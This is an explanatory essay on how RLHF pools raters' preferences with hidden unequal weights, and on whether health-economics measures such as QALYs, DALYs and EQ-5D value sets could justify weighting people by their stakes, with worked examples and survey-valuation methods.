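# Lessons from health metrics for weighting different people's stakes in AI training

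## What is being weighted: judgements, states of health and people

Companies that build AI chatbots ask many people which of two answers they prefer, then train the chatbot to give answers like the preferred ones. The chatbot's behaviour affects some of these people more than others. One may use it for party games and another to manage an illness, but the usual training method does not account for that difference.

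Health economists have worked on a related problem for half a century. Public health services cannot pay for every treatment, so economists devised common units for comparing what different treatments do for different people. The best known are the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) and the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). The history of these units is relevant to whether a standard measure of welfare could justify an AI developer in counting some people's preferences more than others'. Health economists and AI developers both use the word "weights", but they mean different things by it.

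### How preferences train a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a model at this stage tends to reproduce whatever patterns the writing contains, including harmful ones. Developers correct this partly through preference training, which is further training on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Coyne describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the dominant method of preference training.

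Developers usually begin with example answers written by people, but they also ask people to compare answers, because most people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that good examples are expensive, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct answer.

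RLHF then runs in three steps:

1. People known as raters read a prompt and two answers, and pick the better answer. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of such judgements. The prompt asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second reply.
2. The developer fits a reward model to these choices. This is a separate model, often a language model with its final layer replaced, that gives any answer a single score.
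3. The developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. A penalty keeps it close to its earlier behaviour, since the reward model is imperfect and unrestrained training would exploit its errors.

The second step commonly relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into probabilities of choice. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

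The function σ converts any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, a rater picks each with probability 50%. A lead of 1 point raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. The developer fits the reward model by looking for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the probabilities the same, so a score of 2.3 is not an amount of welfare or of anything else. A single choice also records which answer a rater prefers, but not how strongly. A rater whose health depends on the answer and a rater who is passing the time each contribute one choice. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that, when raters differ, standard RLHF even gives more influence to people who waver than to people with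 firm views.

For these reasons, Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, argues that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference". The fitted score reflects a rule for combining different people's comparisons, whether or not anyone chose that rule. Rawat makes the same point about direct preference optimization, a newer method that trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

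### The QALY and the DALY

Health economists start from a scale with fixed ends. A health-state weight is a number for how good a year in a given state of health is, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. Multiplying years by the weight gives QALYs:

QALYs = years in a state × weight of that state.

Ten years at a weight of 0.7 make 7 QALYs. If health changes, the QALYs for each period are added, so four years at 0.9 followed by six years at 0.5 make 3.6 + 3.0 = 6.6 QALYs. The benefit of a treatment is the difference between the QALYs with it and the QALYs with the alternative. A drug that lifts someone from 0.7 to 0.8 for ten years yields 1 QALY, the same as a drug that adds one year in full health.

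Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, trace the term to the early 1970s and its first proposed use in cost-effectiveness analysis to 1977. They also explain that multiplying a state's weight by its duration assumes that the weight is the same however long the state lasts. It also assumes that people are indifferent between one certain year of life and an even chance of two years or none, but studies of such gambles consistently find that they are not. The QALY therefore simplifies what people want even before anyone adds one person's QALYs to another's.

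Turner and colleagues cite a study in which life expectancy at birth in England was 79.67 years for men and 83.33 for women. Adjusting for average health at each age lowered these figures to 68.21 and 68.24. The gap nearly disappeared because women's longer lives included more ill health.

The DALY counts losses. It dates from 1993, when the World Bank used it to compare the burden of diseases around the world, and its scale runs the other way: a disability weight of 0 stands for perfect health and 1 for a state equivalent to being dead. The formula has two parts:

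DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability.

Suppose a man lives for ten years with an illness whose disability weight is 0.3, and dies at an age when he could have expected to live 20 more years. The illness adds 10 × 0.3 = 3 years lived with disability and the death adds 20 years of life lost, for a total of 23 DALYs.

The "20 more years" in this example depends on a decision about how to treat people. Global estimates apply the longest remaining life expectancy recorded at each age in any country to people everywhere. With national figures, a death at 40 would count as a smaller loss in a poor country than in a rich one, and the designers of the measure wanted to avoid that.

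Turner and colleagues advise caution about treating the disability weight as one minus the QALY weight, as some studies do. Since a revision in 2010, the disability weight has measured only loss of health, whereas QALY weights reflect how people value living in a given state. Blindness, for example, can change a person's life a great deal without making them unhealthy in the narrow sense.

### From a questionnaire to a decision

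QALYs directly affect policy in England, where the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund. NICE prefers to measure adults' health with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire covering five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version has five levels of severity for each area, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states of health.

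Turning a set of ticked boxes into a number requires a value set, which NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) describes as a mathematical model built from the public's views about which aspects of health matter most. For the new UK value set, Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, interviewed a representative sample of adults about 102 of the health states, asking in effect how much length of life they would trade for better health. The resulting values range from 1 down to −0.567, with negative values for states that the public considers worse than being dead. NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt this value set, as Lamb (2026) reported for the pharmaceutical industry's trade body in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*.

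NICE then calculates a treatment's cost per QALY, which is its extra cost divided by its extra QALYs, both relative to the alternative. If the drug that lifts patients from 0.7 to 0.8 for ten years costs £28,000 more than existing care, its cost per QALY is £28,000. This is within the £25,000 to £35,000 range that NICE now uses in standard appraisals of medicines. Cost is one of several considerations, and NICE recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates.

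Switching value sets can change these results substantially. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, recalculated 39 past decisions with the new values, keeping the treatments and patients the same. The cost per QALY fell by 11% on average for cancer drugs and rose by 61% for drugs that relieve other conditions without prolonging life. The new values are higher for poor states of health and closer together, so an extra year in poor health is worth more than before and an improvement from poor to better health is worth less.

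### Three things called a weight

The health-state weight changed in those recalculations. It is assigned to a state of health, so two patients who give the same answers on the EQ-5D get the same weight, whoever they are. NICE uses these weights to rank treatments.

A welfare weight belongs to a person, or to a group of people. It is the multiplier on someone's gain or loss when an analyst adds up gains and losses across people:

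total = (welfare weight of person 1 × gain of person 1) + (welfare weight of person 2 × gain of person 2) + …

Health economists by default set every welfare weight at 1, a principle known as "a QALY is a QALY is a QALY". NICE's *The reference case*, from an earlier edition of its methods guide, gives an additional QALY the same weight regardless of the recipient's other characteristics. More recent wording from NICE adds "except in specific circumstances". For severe illness, for example, NICE may multiply the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7. A treatment qualifies because of how much health its patients stand to lose from the condition, and nobody assesses what each patient deserves.

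An influence weight is how much one person's judgements move a trained model. A developer can set it openly by multiplying a rater's choices when fitting the reward model, so that one choice with an influence weight of 3 counts as three identical choices. Recruiting more raters of a certain kind also increases that group's influence, but without a visible multiplier.

Counting everyone's welfare equally may require giving people unequal influence. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. It examines how the total welfare of the people affected would change if the developer gave one source of training data slightly more weight. Under ordinary RLHF, these changes average to zero across the sources, but welfare-optimal weights would require the change to be zero for each source. Ordinary RLHF can therefore leave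 some sources whose greater influence would raise total welfare and others whose greater influence would lower it.

If an AI developer weighted raters by how much they have at stake, that would be a different operation from weighting states of health, because the number would attach to a person and multiply that person's say. A patient whose state has a weight of 0.4 does not have four-tenths of a vote at NICE, since the formula does not add up patients' approval or disapproval of a drug. A low weight also does not always work against the patient. A cure is worth 0.6 QALYs a year to her and only 0.3 to someone whose state has a weight of 0.7. The low weight does work against her when a treatment prolongs life without improving it, and the charge that QALYs discriminate against disabled people starts from that case.

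A person's stake is how much better or worse off they would be under one model behaviour than under another. The closest equivalent in health economics is the QALY *gain*. Health-state weights are only one input to it.

### A case: advice on pain medication

Suppose a developer is training a chatbot on questions about pain medication. A user writes that their pain has returned three hours before the next dose of a strong painkiller and asks what to do. Answer A explains why the interval between doses matters, which other remedies are usually safe to combine with the drug, and which symptoms need urgent care. Answer B says that the chatbot cannot advise on medication and that the user should contact a doctor.

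Of 1,000 raters, 50 depend on such medication and 950 are casual users. Among the patients, 45 prefer A and 5 prefer B. A looks risky to the casual users, of whom 380 prefer A and 570 prefer B. Answer A therefore gets 425 of the 1,000 choices. The Bradley-Terry model fits that share by scoring A about 0.3 points below B, and training pushes the chatbot towards B.

If the developer multiplies each patient's choice by an influence weight of 4.75, the two answers tie at 593.75 weighted choices each. At any higher weight, A wins. Whether a higher weight is justified depends on the stakes. Suppose that all the raters prefer the answer that is better for themselves, and that every patient has the same multiple of a casual user's stake. Then A produces more total welfare exactly when that multiple exceeds 4.75. If patients have ten times as much at stake, an unweighted count selects the worse answer,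 and weighting each choice by the rater's stake corrects the mistake. Every welfare weight in this calculation is 1, so everyone's wellbeing counts equally, and the patients' choices get more influence only because the patients have more wellbeing at stake.

This case is about as favourable to stake-weighting as any, and it depends heavily on its assumptions. Some casual users may have chosen B for the sake of others, such as a teenager who finds the tablets at home. Some patients may prefer an answer that would harm them. Coyne's account of what raters contribute also suggests an alternative reason for listening to patients. If raters' judgements are evidence about which answer is helpful, patients may deserve more influence because they know more about living with the medication, regardless of what they have at stake. If raters instead have authority as representatives of the public, the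 fairness of the procedure matters too, and letting 50 people overrule a majority would have to be defended as fair.

Saying that a patient has ten times as much at stake as a casual user requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger than another's. The raters' choices cannot supply it, because Bradley-Terry scores have no unit of welfare. Health metrics do have a unit, and pain weighs heavily in it. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, an analysis by the Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organisation, reports that pain and discomfort remain the British public's biggest concern among the EQ-5D's five dimensions. The developer is asking whether a measure of that sort could defensibly quantify the difference between the patients and the casual users, and whether that number would justify giving the patients more say.

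## Where unequal weights enter AI preference training

Even if a developer decides not to weight raters by their stakes, the model will reflect some people's preferences more than others', because ordinary preference training weights people unequally when it pools their choices. A proposal to give patients more say has to be compared with those built-in weights. Some recent methods let developers set the weights openly instead.

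### Weights that nobody chose

*The Sign Estimator* derives the built-in weights from the formula for fitting a reward model. Each answer is described by a list of features, such as length, caution and warmth. X is the difference between two answers' lists, and β is the list of values that a particular rater puts on the features. Multiplying each difference by its value and adding the results gives Xᵀβ, which is how strongly the rater prefers the first answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rater picks that answer with probability σ(Xᵀβ).

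Different raters have different β. A developer who wants the highest average utility needs the plain average, E[β]. RLHF instead fits one β̂ as though everybody shared it, and the best fit satisfies

E[σ(Xᵀβ̂)X] = E[σ(Xᵀβ)X],

where the average on the right runs over people as well as comparisons. The fitted model has to reproduce how often the pooled raters chose each kind of answer. If the feature differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a standard identity called Stein's lemma turns each side into a slope multiplied by a preference list. The result is

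β̂ ∝ E[w(β)β], with w(β) = E[σ′(Xᵀβ)].

The sign ∝ means that the two sides point in the same direction. σ′, the slope of σ, equals σ(1 − σ), so it peaks at 0.25 when a rater is equally likely to pick either option and approaches zero when the rater is nearly certain to pick one of them.

In a single comparison with X = 1, a rater with β = 0.5 picks the first answer 62% of the time and has a weight of 0.235. A rater with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time and has a weight of 0.045, about a fifth as much. The weights differ less over a whole dataset, because some pairs are so alike that even raters with strong preferences choose inconsistently. If X follows a standard normal distribution, the two weights are 0.236 and 0.115. The second rater's preference is six times as strong as the first's, but after weighting it influences the fitted model only about three times as much.

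Raters with firm preferences lose influence because no one can choose an answer more than 100% of the time. Doubling β from 3 to 6 raises the chance of picking the first answer only from 95.3% to 99.8%, which barely changes the pooled data.

In an example from the same paper, 70% of users mildly prefer one option, by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30% prefer the alternative by M units. The first option wins about 51% of comparisons however large M is, so RLHF scores it higher. If M is 10, choosing the first option leaves users an average of 2.3 units worse off than the alternative would.

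The paper's fix needs no information about who the raters are. It scores each comparison during fitting only as right or wrong, whereas standard training also penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The test used 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers and 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The fix reduced the angle between the fitted preferences and the true average from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs the fitted model ranked wrongly from 12% to 8%.

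That repair is guaranteed to work only if people's preferences are distributed symmetrically around the average. A small group with very high stakes breaks the symmetry. In the example with the 70% and the 30%, a method that follows the majority on each pair makes the same mistake as RLHF.

β measures how consistently someone chooses, and people can choose consistently because they have a lot at stake, know the subject or have simple tastes. For example, a rater may be certain that emojis are annoying but unsure which of two medical answers is safer. Correcting the built-in weights would therefore restore the influence of firm preferences, which are not always held by the people with high stakes.

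### What comparisons leave out

Two years earlier, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) had proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted in the standard way to pooled preferences ranks answers exactly as a voting rule called the Borda count does. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to the other answers.

They also gave an equivalent description that shows what happens to stakes. It replaces each person's utility for an answer with the answer's position in that person's own ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and then averages the positions. A person whose worst answer means a night in hospital and a person whose worst answer means mild boredom both use the full range from 0 to 1. Intensity disappears completely here because, unlike *The Sign Estimator*, this analysis assumes people always pick the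 answer they prefer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an illustration with the same structure as the painkiller case. A chatbot for college applicants learns to say less about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, because most of its users are well off and prefer other content. But they also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

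Under the Borda count, the winner can also depend on which other answers the developer includes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the rule can fail to choose an answer that beats every rival head to head. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others by three votes to two, but B wins the Borda count because all five raters place it above C. Without C, A would win. The developer's choice of answers can therefore decide which raters' view prevails, even when every rater has one vote.

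How much welfare can this cost? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the loss as distortion, the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a training method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect and a distortion of 3 means that users might get a third of what was possible. Utilities in their model run from 0 to 1, and a number s (they write β) sets how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

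(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

which is about 2.5 when s = 5.

The proof relies on a minority whose strong preference doesn't show up in the comparison data. With s = 5, suppose 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority picks it almost every time, and the majority picks the other answer only 62% of the time. As a result, every pair of answers splits the users about evenly. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20, against 0.08 for each of the others, but it can't be identified from the comparisons.

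When s is large, the lowest distortion RLHF can guarantee is about s, roughly twice this minimum. This distortion can grow exponentially with s if training must also keep the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. In that case, the reward model may fit the most common comparisons well but score a rare pair of answers wrongly, and the chatbot may have to choose between those two answers. Gölz and colleagues found that an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum in every setting they studied. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons.

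These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that real users come close to them. But they rule out the hope that collecting ever more anonymous comparisons will eventually reveal who has the most to lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a similar impossibility result that holds even with unlimited data. A developer who wants to account for the intensity of people's preferences has to know more about each person than a single anonymous vote shows.

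### Weights that a developer sets

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, by Zachary Wojtowicz and colleagues, starts from the point where the developer has that information. Each person n has a separately estimated preference list θₙ, which plays the same role as β above. The developer chooses welfare weights wₙ that add up to 1, and combines the lists:

θ̄_w = Σ wₙθₙ.

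This is the weighted sum that a stake-weighting scheme would need. Wojtowicz and colleagues trace how a model trained towards this sum affects each person by summarising the model's behaviour in an impact vector, which records how much more of each feature the model's choices deliver than coin tosses would. A person's welfare is the impact vector multiplied, feature by feature, by that person's θₙ.

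Suppose a model allocates kidneys, and its choices deliver 2 extra units of life-years gained and 1 extra unit of time already spent waiting. A respondent who values these features at 2 and 1 has a welfare of 2×2 + 1×1 = 5. Another, who values them at 0.5 and 1, has a welfare of 2. Weighting the two respondents equally gives a combined list of values of (1.25, 1) and an average welfare of 3.5. Welfare is linear in the impact vector, which is (2, 1) here, so finding the best behaviour for any set of weights is a linear optimisation problem, which computers solve routinely.

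The usual justification for adding up utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every person ranks risky prospects by expected utility and that society's ranking does so too. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every person is. Then society's ranking must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

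Harsanyi's conditions do not determine the weights. Expected-utility theory gives no common unit for different people, so multiplying a patient's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves W unchanged. Even equal weights are meaningless without a way to compare utilities between people. Adding the condition that society treats everyone symmetrically yields equal weights, but only once the utilities share a unit. *The Sign Estimator* acknowledges a further gap, which is that Harsanyi's utilities describe attitudes to gambles, while raters choose between answers they can see.

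### Harm limits and honest answers

Developers can also obtain weights indirectly, by setting a limit on harm. In the impact framework, a floor bₙ requires person n's welfare to be at least bₙ. With a floor of zero, the model must serve that person at least as well as coin tosses would. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the best model under such floors is also the best model for an ordinary weighted sum, with each wₙ replaced by wₙ + ηₙ. The extra weight ηₙ is zero unless person n's welfare is exactly at the floor. The same method works for groups.

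The painkiller question shows how a floor turns into a weight. Suppose that patients are 5% of users and prefer answer A by 5 units, while the other 95% prefer answer B by 1 unit. With equal weight on every user, the model should always give B, since the preference for B totals 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and the preference for A totals only 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. A floor of zero for the patients requires the model to give A at least half the time. To get the same result without a floor, the patients' combined weight has to rise from 0.05 to 0.19, where the two sides balance. The floor has the same effect as counting each patient 3.8 times. In practice a floor covers many questions together, so the model could make up for a bad answer about painkillers with better answers elsewhere.

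Wojtowicz and colleagues applied floors to preferences over chatbot answers from 2,387 people. Without floors, both ordinary RLHF and direct maximisation of total welfare left some people worse off than coin tosses would have. The floors removed those losses but lowered average welfare, and tighter floors lowered it further. Most of that reduction came from a small number of people whose preferences were hard to accommodate. The framework can also limit how much the rest of the population may lose from accommodating one person, which reduces that person's relative weight.

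A weighting scheme also has to handle people who exaggerate their preferences. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. One such rule is random dictatorship, in which each person n has a fixed probability λₙ of being drawn for each question, and the system gives the answer that the drawn person prefers. Overstating a preference gains nothing, because only its direction counts. A more general family of rules takes a vote on each question, and a person's vote can only move the result towards the option they voted for. A developer can use a single model that varies its answers instead of a lottery, and match the rule's expected effects or come arbitrarily close to them.

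Ordinary RLHF is already nearly a random dictatorship. If the training questions match the questions users later ask, the fitted model has the same expected effect as picking a random rater for each question and following that rater's choice. The weights λₙ are then each rater's share of the labels. When raters are inconsistent, how often they choose each answer also reflects the strength of their preferences, and a rater can gain by answering more decisively than they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues found weaker incentives for raters to answer honestly, because they considered a chatbot that always gives the highest-scoring answer.

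The rule is strategyproof only if a person's weight λₙ does not depend on what that person reports. If a developer weighted users by how much they said they had at stake, the rule would no longer be strategyproof.

The protection reduces welfare, and Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the loss for four sets of real choices. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question, so 1 means unanimity and 0 means an even split. The last column gives the share of the highest achievable welfare that a random dictatorship with equal chances loses.

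| Choices | Options compared | Majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients, described by features such as years waiting | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| LLM responses | Two chatbot answers | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | Possible recipients of donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | Two groups of characters, only one of which survives | 0.41 | 41.8% |

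The losses are smallest where people agree most. In the kidney and food data, people mostly lean the same way and differ in how strongly, while in the other two datasets many people want opposite things. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the losses as limited, and they are, compared with the theoretical worst case, in which a large majority's weak preference beats a small group's strong one and almost all the achievable welfare is lost. Still, a 42% loss is large for a rule meant to keep people honest.

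"Welfare" has a narrow meaning in these results. Respondents in the kidney study chose between two hypothetical patients, so their own access to a kidney was not at stake. The size of θₙ again depends on how consistently someone chose. The calculations show what different rules do with a given set of preferences and weights, but they don't measure how much better or worse off anyone became.

### Buying some people's labels first

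Weights can enter even earlier, when a developer decides whose preferences to collect. Human labels are expensive, so developers increasingly ask an AI model to predict what a person would prefer, but the predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how to allocate a limited number of human labels when AI predictions fill in the rest.

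For each person i they define a utility Uᵢ, equal to 1 minus the average squared error of that person's labels. Buying a real label removes the error on that comparison. The developer then chooses which labels to buy so as to maximise

J = Σ wᵢ (Uᵢ + ε)^ρ / ρ,

with a logarithm in place of the power when ρ = 0. The constant ε is a small positive number, 0.5 in the experiments. The wᵢ express priorities that the developer fixes in advance: each member of a chosen target group gets γ times the weight of anyone else. The exponent ρ, which is at most 1, controls the priority for people whose preferences the data currently represent badly. At ρ = 1 an improvement in accuracy counts the same for everyone with the same wᵢ. At ρ = −5, a given improvement counts about 1.8 times as much for someone with a utility of 0.77 as for someone with 0.90.

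True errors are unknown before the labels are bought, so the method estimates them by comparing the base model's predictions with those of three larger models. It then buys the labels with the largest estimated gain in J, one at a time.

Ding and colleagues tested this on simulated personas, which are written profiles of invented people with generated preferences. "Buying" a label meant revealing one already stored in the dataset. The target group was a random tenth of the personas, and the main setting combined γ = 2 with ρ = −5. With real labels for 20% of comparisons, the trained models achieved 75–86% of the average improvement in predicting preferences that would have come from replacing all AI labels with real ones. The best competing method achieved 50–59%. Thirteen human raters, who did not know which model had written each answer, ranked the new method's answers about as highly as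 those of the model trained on all the real labels, although that model took first place more often.

At ρ = 1, doubling the weight of the target group, a tenth of the personas, sent more than a third of the budget to that group. The accuracy of the group's labels rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, but average accuracy and accuracy for the worst-represented tenth both fell. Lowering ρ to −5 restored 1.2 to 1.5 points of accuracy for the worst-represented tenth.

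Little of this carried over to the trained models. Across four settings of γ and ρ on two datasets, each measure of predictive accuracy for the personas used in training varied by at most 0.13 percentage points. On the same datasets, the new method beat both random selection and selection by the base model's uncertainty by at least 0.37 points. Most of the 75–86% therefore seems to come from using the budget efficiently, and the experiments give little evidence that the weights changed whom the final model served.

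Even a strong effect would not have amounted to weighting people by their stakes. The utility Uᵢ measures how accurately the training data represent a person, so it reaches 1 for anyone whose preferences the data record perfectly, whether those preferences concern painkillers or games. A high wᵢ makes accuracy about that person more valuable to the developer, but it doesn't measure the worth of the person's interests. This makes the weights easier to defend, because a developer can improve a model's accuracy about a group without claiming that the group matters more. For the same reason, the method cannot settle a conflict between two groups whose preferences the developer already knows.

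### Protecting the worst-served group

Max-min training handles conflicts between groups without a weighted sum. The developer estimates each group's utility separately and trains the model to raise the lowest estimate, as in MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024. The size of the worst-served group doesn't matter, nor does how much other groups lose, as long as none of them falls below the new minimum.

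This seems to avoid the choice of w. Ding and colleagues proved that as ρ becomes very negative, their formula selects the max-min allocation whatever positive weights the developer started with, provided that only one allocation is max-min optimal. In the framework of Wojtowicz and colleagues, max-min is the case where everyone has the same floor, set as high as possible. The ηₙ still act as weights, but they follow from the floor.

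A max-min rule needs a way to tell who is worst off, and the available scales can give perverse answers. Suppose two models both improve on coin tosses for everyone. The first gives a pain patient 8 units and a casual user 1, while the second gives them 3 and 2. Max-min favors the second, although the patient loses 5 units and the casual user gains only 1. On this scale, the casual user counts as worst off only because a chatbot can do little for them. Protecting the patient would require a measure of how well each person's life is going. Preference data do not contain that measure, but a health-state weight partly provides it.

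Every method here that uses weights takes them, or the standard that produces them, from outside the method. Ding and colleagues chose their target group at random, which is a sensible way to test a procedure but does not show which users deserve priority. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave it to governance to decide who should set the weights. A developer could give each pain patient a weight of 2, 5 or 20 and the optimisation would run equally well, so it gives no reason to prefer one weight to another.

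## How survey answers become a health-state weight

Health economists derive health-state weights from surveys. An interviewer describes a state of health and asks people to compare it with something else, and a formula converts their answers into a weight. Economists ask the question in several ways, and the same people give very different numbers depending on which version they hear.

### Risking death and giving up years

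In the standard gamble, the respondent chooses between living with a chronic condition for certain and taking a treatment that will either restore perfect health or kill them at once. The interviewer then asks how large a risk of death they would accept, as *Quality of life in age-related macular degeneration*, a review of research on a common cause of sight loss, explains. Suppose someone would accept a risk of 15% and no more. At that point the two options are equally good for them, so the weight w of the condition satisfies

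w = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

where p is the chance of surviving. The condition gets a weight of 0.85.

This equation holds only for people who judge a gamble by its average outcome. *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations* points out that answers to the standard gamble also reflect people's attitudes to risk. Someone who dreads immediate death may refuse any risk of it above 5% even though the condition makes them miserable, and the formula then gives the condition a weight of 0.95. This makes the condition look mild, and a drug that cures it seems to produce few QALYs.

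The time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. For *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, a study of a rare skin-blistering disease, interviewers in the UK asked members of the public to choose between ten years in a described state, followed by death, and a shorter life in full health. They varied the length of the shorter life until the respondent found the two options equally good. If x years in full health are as good as t years in the state, then

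w = x / t.

A respondent who sees no difference between seven healthy years and ten years with the disease gives it a weight of 0.7.

Most EQ-5D valuation studies since 1995 have used the time trade-off. *Study protocol for valuing EQ-5D-3L and EORTC-8D health states* gives two reasons: the method did slightly better than the standard gamble in an early comparison, and the public finds it easier. But the time trade-off has a bias of its own, because people tend to care less about distant years than near ones. Suppose a respondent values a state at 0.7 but counts each year 5% less than the year before. The years she gives up come at the end of her life, when she values them least, so she will accept about 6.4 healthy years in place of ten years in the state. The formula then gives 0.64 instead of 0.7. Analysts usually discount future QALYs as well, at rates that Turner and colleagues put at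 between 1.5% and 5% a year in most national guidelines, so the same impatience can be counted twice.

Other respondents will not give up any time to escape a mild condition. Their answers produce a weight of exactly 1, which implies that a cure is worthless, although they would presumably accept a cure that didn't shorten their lives. In *Trading people versus trading time*, Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005) asked respondents to trade from 50 years of life instead of the usual ten, because they expected more people to give up some time if they had more of it.

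The basic question also fails when a respondent thinks a state is worse than being dead, since nobody can choose fewer than zero healthy years. Researchers used to offer these respondents a choice between dying immediately and spending y years in the state followed by 10 − y years in full health. If the respondent considers the two equally good, then y × w + (10 − y) = 0, so w = −(10 − y)/y. At y = 1 the weight is −9, and a few such answers can dominate an average, so researchers compressed the negative values using a rule they chose themselves.

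The current EQ-5D method puts ten healthy years in front of the ten years in the state. The interviewer looks for the number of healthy years, x, that is as good as the whole 20-year sequence:

10 + 10w = x, so w = (x − 10) / 10.

Someone who would settle for 4 healthy years gives the state a weight of −0.6. Someone who would rather die at once gives it −1, the lowest weight the method allows. If the researchers put 20 healthy years before the state, the lowest weight would be −2, so the limit depends partly on how many healthy years they add. Negative weights matter in practice because prolonging a life in a state that has one counts as a loss of health, as *The QALY is ableist* (Schneider, 2021) emphasises.

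### Ratings, choices and the value set

A visual scale requires no sacrifice. The respondent marks a point on a line, often numbered from 0 to 100. If 0 on the line means dead and 100 means full health, a mark at 65 gives a weight of 0.65. But many lines, including the one on the EQ-5D questionnaire, run from the worst imaginable health to the best. Respondents then have to mark a position for being dead as well, and the analyst rescales:

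w = (v(state) − v(dead)) / (v(full health) − v(dead)),

where v is the position on the line. If the respondent puts dead at 20 and full health at 100, the mark at 65 becomes 45/80, or 0.56.

A discrete choice survey resembles the first two steps of RLHF, with states of health in place of chatbot answers. Each respondent picks the better of two states, and the analyst fits scores to the choices. To turn the scores into weights, the analyst also needs a score for being dead, and can then apply the same rescaling. If full health scores 0, a condition −1 and dead −4, the condition has a weight of 3/4. EQ-5D researchers often combine choices between states with time trade-offs, which supply the missing scale.

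Whatever the question, nobody can ask it about all 3,125 states that the EQ-5D distinguishes. Statisticians collect answers about a selection of states and fit a formula for the rest. In the simplest version, the formula starts at 1 and subtracts a fixed amount for each problem:

w = 1 − loss for mobility − loss for self-care − loss for usual activities − loss for pain − loss for anxiety.

If slight difficulty in walking lowers a health state's weight by 0.05 and moderate pain lowers it by 0.15, a patient with both and no other problem has a weight of 0.80, even if no respondent considered that combination.

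### Trading one group of people against another

In a person trade-off, the respondent takes the role of an official who has to choose between two groups of patients. Suppose one programme would extend the lives of 1,000 healthy people by a year and another would do the same for N people in some state of ill health. If the respondent thinks that the programmes are equally valuable, then 1000 × 1 = N × w, so

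w = 1000 / N.

An answer of 2,500 gives the state a weight of 0.4. The DALY's scale is reversed, so this is a disability weight of 0.6.

The DALY relied on this method in the 1990s. Turner and colleagues describe the first version, from 1993, in which public health experts assigned weights to six classes of disability. For the 1996 revision, a panel of ten health experts evaluated 483 states, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. *The burden of disease and injury in the United States 1996* reports that the panel carried out the full person trade-off for only 22 conditions and rated the others by comparing them with those 22.

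The panel answered two forms of the question. The first was the choice between extending healthy lives and extending the lives of people in the state. The second was the choice between extending 1,000 healthy lives by a year and curing N people of the condition for a year. Each cure is worth 1 − w, so here N = 1000/(1 − w). The organisers required the two answers to imply the same weight. If blindness has a disability weight of 0.6 (w = 0.4), the answer is 2,500 blind people to the first question and about 1,667 to the second.

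In *The value of DALY life*, Arnesen and Nord (1999) objected to this requirement, arguing that the procedure forced people to give answers that violated their ethical beliefs. A respondent who believes that a blind person's life is as worth extending as a sighted person's would answer 1,000 to the first question, which makes w equal to 1. But then a cure for blindness is worth 1 − 1 = 0, and no number of cures can match the other programme. If she thinks curing blindness has any value, she has to go back and rank blind people's lives below sighted people's.

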